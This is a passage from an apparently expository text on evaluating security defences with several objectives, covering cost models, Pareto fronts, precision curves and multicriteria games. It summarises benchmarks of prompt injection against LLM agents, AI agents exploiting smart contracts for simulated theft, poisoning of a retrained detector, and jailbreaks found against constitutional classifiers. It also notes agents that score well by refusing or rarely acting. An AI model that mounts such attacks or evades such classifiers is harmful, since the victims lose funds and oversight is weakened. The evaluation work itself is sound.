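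Economists had questioned completeness much earlier. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) presents a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that doesn't assume completeness. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* covers people who are also unsure of the probabilities, as an operator often is about how often anyone will attack, so both the probabilities and the utilities can vary within the set.

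One argument for completing the manager's preferences is that she could otherwise trade her way to a worse setting. She can avoid this without a single utility if she remembers her earlier choices and refuses any option worse than one she has already given up. Without that rule, she might switch from the strict setting to the middle one, since she has no preference between them. If a vendor then offered a version of the strict setting with 4.5 hours of outage, she might switch again, because her utilities also disagree about that version and the middle setting. She would end up with half an hour more outage than under the original strict setting, and nothing in return.

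### When losses add up

An evaluator who does have complete preferences still has to assign a utility to each combination of attributes, such as a breach together with an outage. The usual shortcut is to score each attribute separately and add the scores:

$$u(x_1,x_2) = k_1u_1(x_1) + k_2u_2(x_2)$$

Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* explains when a person's overall utility can be written as a sum of separate utilities for each attribute. The person must care only about the probabilities of each attribute's levels, not about which levels occur together. To test this, the evaluator offers two coin tosses. The first gives either both a breach and an outage or neither. The second gives either a breach alone or an outage alone. Each incident has a probability of one half in both tosses, so a person whose utilities add up is indifferent between them.

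A hospital might well not be indifferent between the two coin tosses. Suppose its loss is 100 from a breach, 24 from a day's outage, and 200 from both at once, because the staff who would restore the system are busy with the breach. The first toss, which gives both harms or neither, then has an expected loss of 100. The second, which gives one harm or the other, has an expected loss of 62. An additive score gives 62 for both tosses.

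The mistake matters when an adversary can choose the combination. Suppose two defences each suffer a breach in 5% of years and an outage in 5% of years, but one always suffers both together and the other never does. Their expected losses are 10 and 6.2 a year respectively, because the two failures do more harm together than separately. An evaluator who tests for breaches and outages separately and adds the results would score both defences at 6.2. An attacker who knows that the losses compound has a reason to cause both failures together. The combined loss can also be less than the sum, since a second theft of the same records does less harm than the first.

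Keeney and Raiffa also give a weaker condition, that a person's ranking of gambles over one attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other. If this is true of both attributes, the formula needs only one more term, a constant times $u_1u_2$, to account for the interaction.

### Several stakeholders

So far, one undecided manager held both values of a breach. Suppose instead that the medical director thinks a breach is as bad as 20 hours of outage, and the privacy officer thinks it is as bad as 200. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that in some economic examples a decision maker is really several agents, each with their own utility. If the two can act only when they agree, the hospital's preferences are incomplete in the way Dubra and colleagues describe.

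In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that gives the conditions the hospital needs for a single utility. If each person's preferences and the group's preferences all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, though the theorem doesn't provide the weights.

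With equal weights, the choice of setting can depend on the units used to measure each person's losses. If the hospital measures both people's losses in hours of outage and adds them, the strict setting has a total loss of 12.4 and the middle setting 15.2, so strict is better. If it measures both in breaches, the medical director's losses shrink by a factor of 20 and the privacy officer's by 200. The totals are then 0.26 for strict and 0.175 for middle, so middle is better, even though neither person has changed their mind. Because each person's unit is arbitrary, the stakeholders have to agree on how much one person's loss counts against another's, which they cannot determine by testing the filter.

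### Putting a price on security

Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (Iannacone and Bridges, 2019) reviewed earlier ways of reducing security to one number. Many required users to convert a damaged reputation into lost revenue, or to rank the importance of things they couldn't compare. The resulting scores were easy to compare but hard to interpret.

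A badly chosen score can also reward the wrong behaviour. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, automatic systems competed to find and patch flaws in software. An entry's score was the product of its points for keeping services running, resisting attacks and attacking opponents. One team claimed that, in its simulation, an entry that did nothing would have come third.

Iannacone and Bridges propose counting everything in dollars:

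$$C_{\text{total}} = \sum_i C_{\text{breach},i} + C_{\text{labour}} + C_{\text{resources}}$$

Labour and resources each have four parts: setting the system up, running it when there are no alerts, sorting real alerts from false ones, and responding to real attacks. They include licences, storage and the time that ordinary employees lose.

Iannacone and Bridges suggest valuing staff time at \$70 an hour. A junior analyst spends 10 minutes on an alert and passes half of the alerts on to senior colleagues, who take two hours each, so an average alert costs about \$80. Of the two detectors in the first section, the first raises about 9,900 more false alarms, which cost about \$790,000 at \$80 each. Its eight extra detections are therefore worth having only if a missed attack costs more than about \$99,000. A few security teams told Iannacone and Bridges that they pass on about 90% of alerts,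 which would raise the cost of an alert to about \$138 and the threshold to about \$170,000.

The cost of a breach is much less certain. In the model it grows with the number of days $t$ before the defenders contain the breach:

$$f(t) = b\,e^{-\alpha/t^2}$$

Here $b$ is the maximum cost, and $\alpha$ controls how slowly the cost approaches $b$. Iannacone and Bridges set both from an industry report for 2018. Organisations took an average of 197 days to notice a breach. Those that then contained it within 30 days lost \$3.09 million on average, and those that took longer lost \$4.25 million. The fitted curve gives about \$3.1 million for a breach contained on day 197, but only about \$7 for one contained on day 30. The fit assumes that every breach had already lasted 197 days, so no data support the early part of the curve, which is a serious weakness in a model meant to reward early detection.

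Iannacone and Bridges acknowledge how uncertain such inputs are. They examined which ones matter most, an analysis they found in no earlier cost model. One-off costs matter least over long periods. The most influential inputs are the frequency, type and cost of attacks, along with the detector's error rates. The same industry report gives separate figures for "mega breaches", which cost about a hundred times as much as ordinary ones, and using those figures instead could change the total by about \$100 million.

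They also argue that wrong inputs do little harm when an evaluator compares similar tools, because the ranking stays correct as long as every tool gets the same inputs. This is true if one tool dominates the other or if all the costs are wrong by the same factor. But with the two detectors above, an evaluator who uses \$50,000 as the cost of a missed attack when the real cost is \$200,000 will buy the wrong one.

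### Benchmarks that count dollars

Recent tests of language-model agents also report results in dollars. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, gave eight agents 40 real flaws in 25 software systems. Organisations had paid outsiders between \$10 and \$30,485 for reporting each one. For every flaw, an agent had to find it, attack it after reading a description of it, and patch it, with up to three attempts at each task. Five of the agents had these results for finding and patching:

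| Agent | Flaws found | Bounties for those | Flaws patched | Bounties for those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 5 | \$3,720 | 36 | \$14,152 |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 2 | \$2,400 | 36 | \$14,422 |
| Claude Code | 2 | \$1,350 | 35 | \$13,862 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 2 | \$1,025 | 24 | \$11,285 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 1 | \$1,080 | 18 | \$3,832 |

The dollar totals can rank agents differently from the success rates. The Gemini agent found one flaw and earned more than the Claude 3.7 agent, which found two. Zhang and colleagues also report that the agents completed \$69,508 worth of patching, but this total across all eight agents counts a flaw once for every agent that patched it.

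A bounty is what an organisation pays an outsider for reporting a security flaw. The amount depends on the organisation's budget and on what outsiders will work for. The organisation's customers could lose far more than that if a criminal found the flaw first. Zhang and colleagues give no dollar value for the attack tasks because the harm from an attack is harder to quantify.

Smart contracts offer a way around this problem. They are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically, so a flaw can allow direct theft, and researchers can use a simulation to measure how much a thief would get. At the end of 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, used simulated copies of the blockchains to test ten models on 405 contracts that thieves had robbed from 2020 to 2025. Between them, the models broke 207 contracts and took a simulated \$550.1 million.

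Some models may have seen accounts of the older thefts in training. Of the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, the best three models together exploited 19, about 56%, for up to \$4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues call this a lower bound on the economic harm such models could cause.

They prefer dollars to success rates because attackers care about money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both "solved" one contract, but GPT-5 took \$1.12 million from it and Opus 4.5 took \$3.5 million, a difference that a success rate would miss. However, that contract accounts for most of Opus 4.5's total of \$3.7 million on the newer thefts. Two contracts supplied 92% of what the models took from this newer group. Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a theft's value and the complexity of the contract's code. The value depended mainly on how much money the contract held on the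 day of the theft, so a dollar total measures the victims' balances as well as the agent's skill.

A simulated gain also differs from a real one. Each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, which a real thief would have to own or borrow. No rival thief or defender acted in the simulation. All the contracts were known to be vulnerable, so the totals leave out the cost of searching through safe ones.

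Xiao and colleagues addressed this last point by running two agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, together worth \$3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's run cost \$3,476, leaving a profit of \$218. If it had missed the more valuable flaw, worth about \$2,500, it would have lost about \$2,300. In reality, a volunteer rescued the money at risk from one flaw, and a thief used the other to take about \$1,000 four days after the agents found it.

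Anthropic repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 thefts reported after the start of the year. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took a simulated \$35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. It was the only model to break all 12 contracts. The comparison covers only Anthropic's own models, and with so few contracts, one or two that hold large sums can account for most of the dollar gap between models.

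Other tests from 2026 show how much results depend on the set-up. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested five agents on 22 thefts that took place after mid-February. The agents had to prepare their own funds, received no hints, and succeeded only if they ended with a profit. All 110 attempts failed. On an earlier benchmark's selected tasks, the best agent had succeeded 72.2% of the time.

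*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier by giving the agents the flawed function and the type of flaw. It reports two scores for 200 past thefts. The first is the total simulated profit, and the second is the agent's profit as a share of the real thief's, capped at 1 and averaged over all the thefts.

| Model | Average share of the thief's profit | Total profit |
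|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.44 | \$57.4 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | \$25.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | \$45.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.37 | \$44.7 million |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.25 | \$35.0 million |

GPT-5.4 ranks second by average share and last of these five by total profit. The average share counts a theft of a few hundred dollars as much as one of many millions, which suits an evaluator who wants to know how often an agent can complete an attack. An insurer who would pay for the losses should look at total profit.

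### Rare large losses and risk aversion

Totals and averages are unstable when a few losses are enormous. In Huang and colleagues' full collection of 541 thefts, the median profit was \$49,000 but the mean was \$2.1 million. The largest theft, at \$513 million, made up nearly half of the total, and without it the mean would be about \$1.1 million. An evaluator who drew 200 of these thefts at random would miss the largest one more often than not. She would then greatly underestimate the average loss, and she couldn't detect the error from her sample.

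Ulvila and Gaffney's decision tree and the other cost formulas above compare expected costs, which can lead to the wrong choice even when the expected costs are correct. They treat a certain loss of \$1 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing \$1 million as equally bad, but a *risk-averse* person prefers the certain loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow for this preference because the utility of money doesn't have to be proportional to the amount.

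Suppose a company with \$10 million is choosing between two defences. The first costs \$300,000 a year in staff time and stops every serious breach. The second costs nothing to run but leaves a 2% yearly chance of a \$9 million breach, an expected loss of \$180,000. The second is better by \$120,000 a year in expected dollars.

Now let the company's utility be the natural logarithm of the money it has left, in millions of dollars. This is a common way to represent risk aversion. Under it, losing half its money is equally bad for the company however much it has.

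$$\text{First defence: } \ln 9.7 = 2.272 \qquad \text{Second defence: } 0.98\ln 10 + 0.02\ln 1 = 2.257$$

The first defence has the higher expected utility. For this company, the risk of the breach is as bad as a certain loss of about \$450,000, which is two and a half times the expected loss.

A company with \$1 billion and the same kind of utility should choose the second defence, because the risk is only as bad for it as losing about \$181,000 for certain. The smaller company could also choose the second defence if an insurer would cover the whole breach for less than \$300,000 a year.

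## Tradeoff curves and Pareto fronts

The two companies at the end of the last section could buy the same two defences, but the smaller company had good reason to choose differently from the larger one. An evaluator who publishes results for both can't rank the defences by a single expected utility. She can still report several scores for each defence and leave out any that neither company should choose.

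### Discarding dominated systems

To do this, the evaluator chooses the objectives, measures every system on each objective, discards the dominated systems and reports the rest with their scores. If $f_i(a)$ is the score of system $a$ on objective $i$, and higher scores are better, then $a$ dominates $b$ when

$$f_i(a) \ge f_i(b)\ \text{for every } i \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_i(a) > f_i(b)\ \text{for at least one } i$$

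The systems that no available system dominates make up the *Pareto front*.

Suppose a company wants to protect an assistant that reads e-mail and acts on it. It could use a keyword filter, a second language model that checks each message, a restricted mode in which the assistant can't send anything, or no defence. The figures in this example are invented.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed | Added computing cost |
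|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Checking model | 84% | 12% | 40% |
| Keyword filter | 80% | 15% | 1% |
| Restricted mode | 62% | 2% | 0% |

On tasks and attacks alone, the checking model dominates the keyword filter. Anyone who wants more completed tasks and fewer successful attacks should prefer it, however they weigh the two, so the evaluator can discard the keyword filter. The remaining three options form the Pareto front because, in any pair of them, one completes more tasks and the other allows fewer successful attacks.

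This rule assumes that the operator will use only one system. The EMERALD-like detector in an earlier section was dominated, but adding it to a better detector still lowered the expected cost.

The front also depends on which objectives the evaluator includes. If she counts computation, the keyword filter is back on the front, because it uses far less than the checking model. Leaving out an objective can remove a defence that some operators need. Adding an objective that nobody cares about can keep a defence on the front even though no operator should choose it.

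Some tests of language-model agents don't measure task success. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that InjecAgent is one of them, so its results can't show whether a defence blocks attacks by making the agent less useful. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on InjecAgent.

### Detection rate against precision

The scale of a tradeoff plot can hide differences that matter to a security team. On a full ROC plot, false alarm rates of 0.001 and 0.005 almost coincide. But if the detection rate is 70% and the base rate is the 6.52 × 10⁻⁵ of the DARPA evaluation, about one alarm in 23 is real at the lower false alarm rate and one in 110 at the higher rate.

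Cárdenas and colleagues therefore replace the false alarm rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real. They call the plot of detection rate against precision the *intrusion detector operating characteristic*, or IDOC. Precision depends on the base rate, so they draw a separate curve for each base rate the operator thinks possible. In their DARPA example, the Columbia detector's best setting catches 67.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.000276. The table shows where this setting would appear on several of these curves.

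| Share of events that are attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% |

An operator who knows only that attacks make up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 events can see that between 20% and 71% of alarms will be real. The ROC curve doesn't show this range, because it is the same for every base rate.

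Precision has to be paired with a second score, since a detector can reach very high precision by almost never raising an alarm. Axelsson suggested the share of events raising no alarm that are harmless. Cárdenas and colleagues reject this score because it is close to 1 for every detector when attacks are rare. At the DARPA base rate, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.99993. They chose the detection rate instead because it can vary over the whole range from 0 to 1.

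Cárdenas (2006), in *Design and Evaluation of Decision Making Algorithms for Information Security*, his doctoral thesis, renames the curve the *Bayesian ROC*, or B-ROC. He also reverses the horizontal axis to show the share of alarms that are false, so that good detectors appear at the top left, as on a ROC plot. Random guessing becomes a vertical line at $1-p$. According to Mages, Almgren and Rohner (2022), in *Towards an information-theoretic framework of intrusion detection for composed systems*, the IDOC is the precision-recall curve under another name, usually drawn for several base rates. (Recall is the detection rate.)

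These axes make the tradeoff much clearer for the company in the first section, which is choosing between two detectors. At its base rate of one attack in 10,000 events, the detector that catches 88% of attacks has a precision of 0.9%, and the one that catches 80% has a precision of 44%. Neither dominates the other, but many buyers would easily choose the second.

Changing the axes can also change which systems dominate. Suppose a new detector catches 90% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.0015, and an old one catches 50% with a false alarm rate of 0.001. Neither dominates on a ROC plot, because the old detector has fewer false alarms. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the new detector has a precision of 5.7% against 4.8%, so it is better on both IDOC axes, precision and detection rate. The IDOC comparison is more useful here, because an operator who wanted fewer alarms could ignore a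 third of the new detector's alarms at random and still catch 60% of attacks, with no more false alarms than the old detector.

Precision is a worse guide when the attacker controls the base rate. Cárdenas and colleagues show that an intruder lowers an IDOC curve the most by attacking as rarely as the operator thinks possible. If the intruder halved his attacks, precision at the Columbia setting would fall from 14% to 7%, so the detector would look worse even though half as many attacks would get through. Expected cost, by contrast, is usually greatest at the highest base rate. An operator who uses precision should therefore also report how many attacks get through.

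### Performance as attacks get stronger

A ROC or IDOC curve shows the settings the operator can choose. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) instead plots a *security evaluation curve*, which shows a classifier's performance against the strength of the attack, which the attacker chooses. The left end of the curve is the score from an ordinary test with no attack, and the slope shows how quickly performance falls as attacks get stronger. One classifier dominates another if it does at least as well at every strength and better at one or more.

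One of their experiments uses a detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal web packets and raises an alarm when a packet looks unusual. Since normal traffic changes, the operator keeps retraining the detector on newly collected packets. An attacker can exploit this by sending packets that contain the same bytes as his planned attack in a shuffled order. These packets do no harm, so nobody removes them from the training data, and the detector learns to treat packets with those byte counts as normal.

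Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 harmless packets from a web server and as many as 20,000 from the attacker. They tested it on 20,000 harmless packets from the next day and 205 malicious ones. They compared two values of $\gamma$, which controls how closely the detector fits individual training packets. Without an attack, the detector performed slightly better with a $\gamma$ of 0.5 than with 0.01. Once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training packets, performance at 0.5 dropped sharply and fell below performance at 0.01, which hardly changed until the attacker's share passed 30%.

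The experiment shows that a detector can do very slightly better in an ordinary test and still have a serious weakness. It is less informative about how useful either detector would be in practice, because the performance score is the area under the ROC curve for false alarm rates up to 10%. At a 10% rate, a detector would flag 2,000 of the 20,000 harmless packets.

In Biggio and colleagues' spam experiment, one of eight filters dominated the others. The filters combined two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes. The simulated spammer knew the weight each filter gave to every word and could add or disguise a limited number of words in each message. The filters performed about equally well when he changed nothing, and all of them failed completely by the time he could change 30 to 50 words. Between these extremes, the dominant filter, which had a 20,000-word vocabulary, always did better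 than the other seven. An operator can therefore choose it without knowing how many words spammers will change.

Sometimes no single number describes the strength of an attack. Biggio and colleagues also studied a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. At a setting that accepts 90% of genuine users, it wrongly accepts 0.1% of impostors. That rises to about 10% if the impostors have a perfect copy of the face, and about 70% if they have a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The evaluator can report these rates as separate objectives. The researchers acknowledge that assuming perfect copies is pessimistic.

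A security evaluation curve is also only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe an earlier study whose strongest attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a detector. The attack suited simpler detectors, and better attacks later evaded this kind of detector too. An attack that makes only the smallest change needed to succeed can also make a system look safer than it is. Biggio and Roli recommend assuming that the attacker uses all the strength available at each point on the curve.

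### What crossing curves settle

When two curves cross, neither system dominates, but the operator may still have enough information to choose. In the traffic experiment, the operator needs to know only whether an attacker could supply more than about 1% of the training packets. For most operators who are unsure, a $\gamma$ of 0.01 is the sensible choice, because the curves show that it loses little performance if nobody attacks, while 0.5 can fail badly if somebody does. If the loss without an attack were large, they would need to know how likely an attack was.

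When two ROC curves cross, an operator who knows the costs can use the equal-cost lines from an earlier section to choose between the detectors. Cárdenas argues that a B-ROC plot can sometimes show which detector is better even when the costs are unknown, and gives an example with a base rate of one in 1,000.

The B-ROC curves still cross, because two settings with the same detection and false alarm rates also have the same precision. However, the plot may show that they cross where precision is too low to be acceptable. Suppose two ROC curves cross where both detectors catch 80% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, only 1.6% of the alarms at that point are real. An operator who wants at least one alarm in ten to be real needs a false alarm rate below 0.9%. If the curves don't cross again in that range, one detector is better at every setting the operator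 would accept. The operator can make this comparison without specifying costs, but must choose a minimum acceptable precision.

Without such a limit, tradeoff curves that cross don't show which learner is best overall or which operating setting to use, as Mages and colleagues note.

### Three scores for language-model agents

Current evaluations of language-model agents usually report several scores. Many follow AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat environments, and hides instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. As *SecOPD* (2026) describes it, the test has 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and it reports three rates:

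- *utility*, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack;
- *utility under attack*, the share that it completes when there is one;
- *attack success rate*, here the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

*CT0* (2026) shows why a low attack success rate can mislead. It tests guards that inspect an agent's actions, using 32 of these tasks with two fixed attacks each. Two of the guards use language models, labeled S1 and S2 in the paper.

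| Guard | Tasks completed without attack (of 32) | Successful attacks (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 16 |
| S1 | 13 | 4 |
| S2 | 22 | 2 |

The S1 guard greatly reduces attack success compared with having no guard, but it also stops the agent from completing ten ordinary tasks, and the S2 guard dominates it.

A third guard, which looks for fixed patterns of text, blocked all 64 attacks, so none of the options in the table can dominate it. With this guard, the agent completed the user's task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, compared with 42 without a guard.

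Even these scores don't establish how many runs were both useful and safe, because an agent can complete the user's task and the attacker's task in the same run. The unguarded agent completed 42 user tasks under attack and carried out 16 attacks. Between 26 and 42 of its runs were therefore both useful and safe, with the lower figure applying if the user's task also succeeded in every run where an attack did. Even 26 is more than the pattern-matching guard's 18, so the unguarded agent produced more useful and safe runs, though the 16 successful attacks might do enough harm to outweigh that advantage. Reporting the number of runs for each of the four combinations of user and attacker success would give the exact count.

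Large losses of utility also occur with newer models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Using the filter and going without it are both on the Pareto front in this test, although few users would give up so many tasks to prevent so few attacks. The zero success rate also depended on the attacks being fixed, since 8.2% of attacks generated to get past the defence succeeded.

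An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it rarely acts. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with its default instructions, but it often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. They also compared two ways of counting successful attacks. The strict count includes only cases where the agent completed the attacker's goal with the right details, while the relaxed count also includes failed attempts. An evaluator who plots attack success has to say which count she used, since a defence may look better on one of them.

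### Attacks, refusals and computing cost

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* screen conversations with a language model for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports how well they block jailbreaks, how many harmless requests they refuse and how much computation they add. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

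Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare newer versions on the same kinds of objective in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid people to look for attacks that would work on many different questions. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The *exchange classifier* in the table reads each reply together with the request that led to it. The two-stage version first uses a classifier that needs little compute, then sends only suspicious conversations to one that needs more.

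| System | High-risk flaws per million attempts | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 18.7 | about 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 8.8 | 0.19 |
| Production version | 5.1 | under 0.025 |

The production version dominates the other three on these scores, and it flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. The researchers set the previous-generation and exchange systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection, so the refusal rates come from different data. Fixing one objective, here the refusal rate, makes it easier to compare systems on the others.

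The two-stage system also dominates the exchange classifier in the table, but not if the time taken to find high-risk flaws is added as an objective. These flaws took 33 hours to find on average in the two-stage system, and longer in the exchange classifier. An operator who wants to delay attackers might therefore still prefer the exchange classifier. Neither measure covers every attacker. Experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found attacks on the two-stage system that worked across the forbidden questions.

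The differences in flaw rates are also uncertain because they come from few flaws. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. If both systems were equally vulnerable and testers found flaws at random, they would have found two or fewer of the 15 flaws in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The researchers also changed the payments and questions before testing the two-stage system, so its rate is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The difference in computing cost is much better established because it doesn't depend on what testers happened to find.

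### Noisy fronts and crowded fronts

Small measurement errors can change which systems are on the front. In the CT0 test, the unguarded agent is on the front only because it completed 23 tasks and the S2-guarded agent completed 22. If the guarded agent had completed one more, it would have dominated the unguarded agent. Repeating the test could easily produce that result.

The wording of a test can affect its results as much as chance does. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) put threat-related wording into the name of a harmless tool in AgentDojo. The completion rate for ordinary tasks that required the tool fell from 33.9% to 28.6%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.7 to 10 points. The rate for tasks that didn't use the tool rose by 5.2 points. The paper treats this effect as suggestive, but a shift of that size could reverse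 the ranking of two similar defences.

Automatic scoring can introduce errors. *SecOPD* trains a model to resist injected instructions and examines 46 maths problems that the original model got right but the defended model was marked wrong on. In 12 of them, the scoring program had marked a correct answer wrong. Only four were errors of reasoning. Relying on the automatic score would therefore overstate how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness.

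An evaluator can show how stable a Pareto front is by repeatedly resampling her test results with replacement and reporting how often each system is on the front. This captures chance variation in the choice of tasks, but not errors in wording or scoring that affect every sample.

A front also becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows, because more of the systems end up on it. Suppose ten systems have unrelated rankings on each objective, with no ties. On average, about 2.9 systems are on the front with two objectives, 5.1 with three, and 6.9 with four. With ten objectives, nearly every system is on the front, because almost any system will beat any other on at least one objective. Real objectives are usually related, which makes the front smaller if systems that do well on one objective tend to do well on the others, and larger if the objectives conflict.

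Even a small, accurate front doesn't identify a single best option. In the e-mail assistant example, discarding the keyword filter still leaves three options. A composite score would rank them, but someone would have to choose its weights. Without weights, the evaluator can still report what each step along the front gains and loses. Moving from no defence to the checking model lowers task completion by 6 percentage points and attack success by 18. Moving from the checking model to the restricted mode lowers task completion by another 22 points and attack success by only 10 more.

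## Several objectives when the adversary moves last

Each option for the e-mail assistant had a task completion rate and an attack success rate. Comparing such pairs makes sense only if both scores can occur together. With a fixed set of attacks, the evaluator can measure both in the same test. But when an adversary chooses his attack after seeing the defence, the attack that most harms security may differ from the one that most harms usability. If the evaluator reports the worst result for each objective, she may report a pair of scores that no single attack can produce.

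### Worst cases that can't occur together

In this invented example, attack A steals data, and attack B makes the defence lock out ordinary users. Each pair gives the security loss first and the usability loss second.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Worst loss on each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Defence 2 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

Defence 2 dominates defence 1 in the last column, but the attacker has to choose between A and B, so he can't cause a loss of (4, 4). If an operator weights the two losses equally, defence 1 has a weighted loss of 2 under either attack, and defence 2 has one of 3.

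With other weights, defence 2 is better only if an operator gives one objective more than three times the weight of the other. If security has weight $w$ and usability $1-w$, defence 1 loses $4w$ under A and $4(1-w)$ under B. The larger of these is less than defence 2's loss of 3 for every $w$ between 1/4 and 3/4.

In general, if attack $a$ causes a loss of $L_i(a)$ on objective $i$, then

$$\max_a \sum_i w_i L_i(a)\ \le\ \sum_i w_i \max_a L_i(a)$$

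The left side is the worst weighted loss that one attack can cause, and the right side is the sum of the separate worst cases. For defence 1 with equal weights, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. The two sides are equal only when a single attack is the worst on every objective with nonzero weight.

Taking the worst case for each objective separately is still the right way to test whether a defence stays within fixed limits. If the operator can't accept a loss above 3 on either objective, defence 2 is always acceptable, but defence 1 breaks one of the limits under either attack. A loss of (4, 4) could also occur if two attackers used A and B at the same time and both did their full damage. An evaluator who doesn't know her readers' weights or limits can publish the losses from each attack so readers can apply their own.

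### Expected cost and precision have different worst intruders

The bounded intruder of Cárdenas and colleagues faces the same choice, because he usually raises expected cost the most by attacking as often as he can and worsens the IDOC curve the most by attacking as rarely as he can.

The Columbia detector's best setting in the DARPA example shows how far apart the two worst cases can be. The table assumes that a miss costs 58.82 times as much as a false alarm, and that the intruder can halve or double the estimated base rate but can't change the detector's error rates.

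| Base rate | Expected cost per million sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 899 | 7% |
| The estimate | 1,523 | 14% |
| Twice the estimate | 2,770 | 24% |

The worst-case cost of 2,770 occurs when the intruder attacks twice as often as expected, and the worst-case precision of 7% occurs when the intruder attacks half as often as expected. Since these can't both happen, an evaluator shouldn't present the two figures as a single outcome. She can avoid this by reporting whole rows of the table, which pair each cost with the precision at the same attack rate.

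### Games with vector payoffs

Game theorists study this problem as a *game with vector payoffs*, in which each pair of choices leads to a list of payoffs, one for each objective. *A survey of solution concepts in multicriteria games* (Anand, Shashishekhar and colleagues, 1995) reports that Lloyd Shapley first defined an equilibrium for such games, prompted by a combat problem. In his 1959 definition, two strategies are in equilibrium if neither player, by changing only his own strategy, can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Shapley showed that players can find an equilibrium by each choosing weights for the objectives and solving the resulting game. The players may choose different weights, so that game need not be zero-sum, even if their interests are opposed on every objective.

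This definition rules out very little in the example above. If the attacker uses A between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, the operator's only equilibrium strategy is defence 1, because it is better than defence 2 on at least one objective and worse on neither. If he uses A at any other frequency, any mix of the two defences is an equilibrium strategy, including always using defence 2. The attacker never has a reason to change strategy, because he can increase one loss only by reducing the other.

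*On two solution concepts in a class of multicriteria games* (2014) describes the lack of a unique solution as the main criticism of games with several objectives. Ghose and Prasad, in *Solution Concepts in Two-Person Multicriteria Games*, note that a strategy from one equilibrium may not be in equilibrium with an opponent's strategy from another. Reaching an equilibrium can therefore require some cooperation with the opponent, which a defender can't expect from an attacker.

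In 1989, Ghose and Prasad proposed judging a strategy by what it guarantees. If the defender uses strategy $x$ and the attacker uses $y$, where both may be random mixes, the defender's *security level* on objective $i$ is her worst expected loss on it:

$$\bar L_i(x) = \max_y L_i(x,y)$$

A strategy is a *Pareto-optimal security strategy* if no other strategy's security levels dominate its own. In the example, a defender who uses defence 1 with probability $x$ has a security level of $3+x$ on both objectives. The only Pareto-optimal security strategy is therefore always to use defence 2.

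These strategies are based on separate worst cases, which assumes that the opponent can play a different strategy against each objective. Ghose and Prasad's method for finding them gives each objective a weight and lets the opponent do this, while the defender has to use the same strategy for every objective. The opponent has four combinations with two attacks and two objectives, and 1,000 with ten attacks and three objectives. One of the four uses A against security and B against usability, which gives defence 1 the impossible losses (4, 4). *Pareto-optimal security strategies as minimax strategies of a standard matrix game* (1999) proves that a strategy is Pareto-optimal in this sense exactly when it minimises the worst loss in an ordinary game with suitably weighted objectives.

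Sometimes the separate worst cases do occur together. One of Ghose and Prasad's examples has the losses below, labelled here as defences and attacks.

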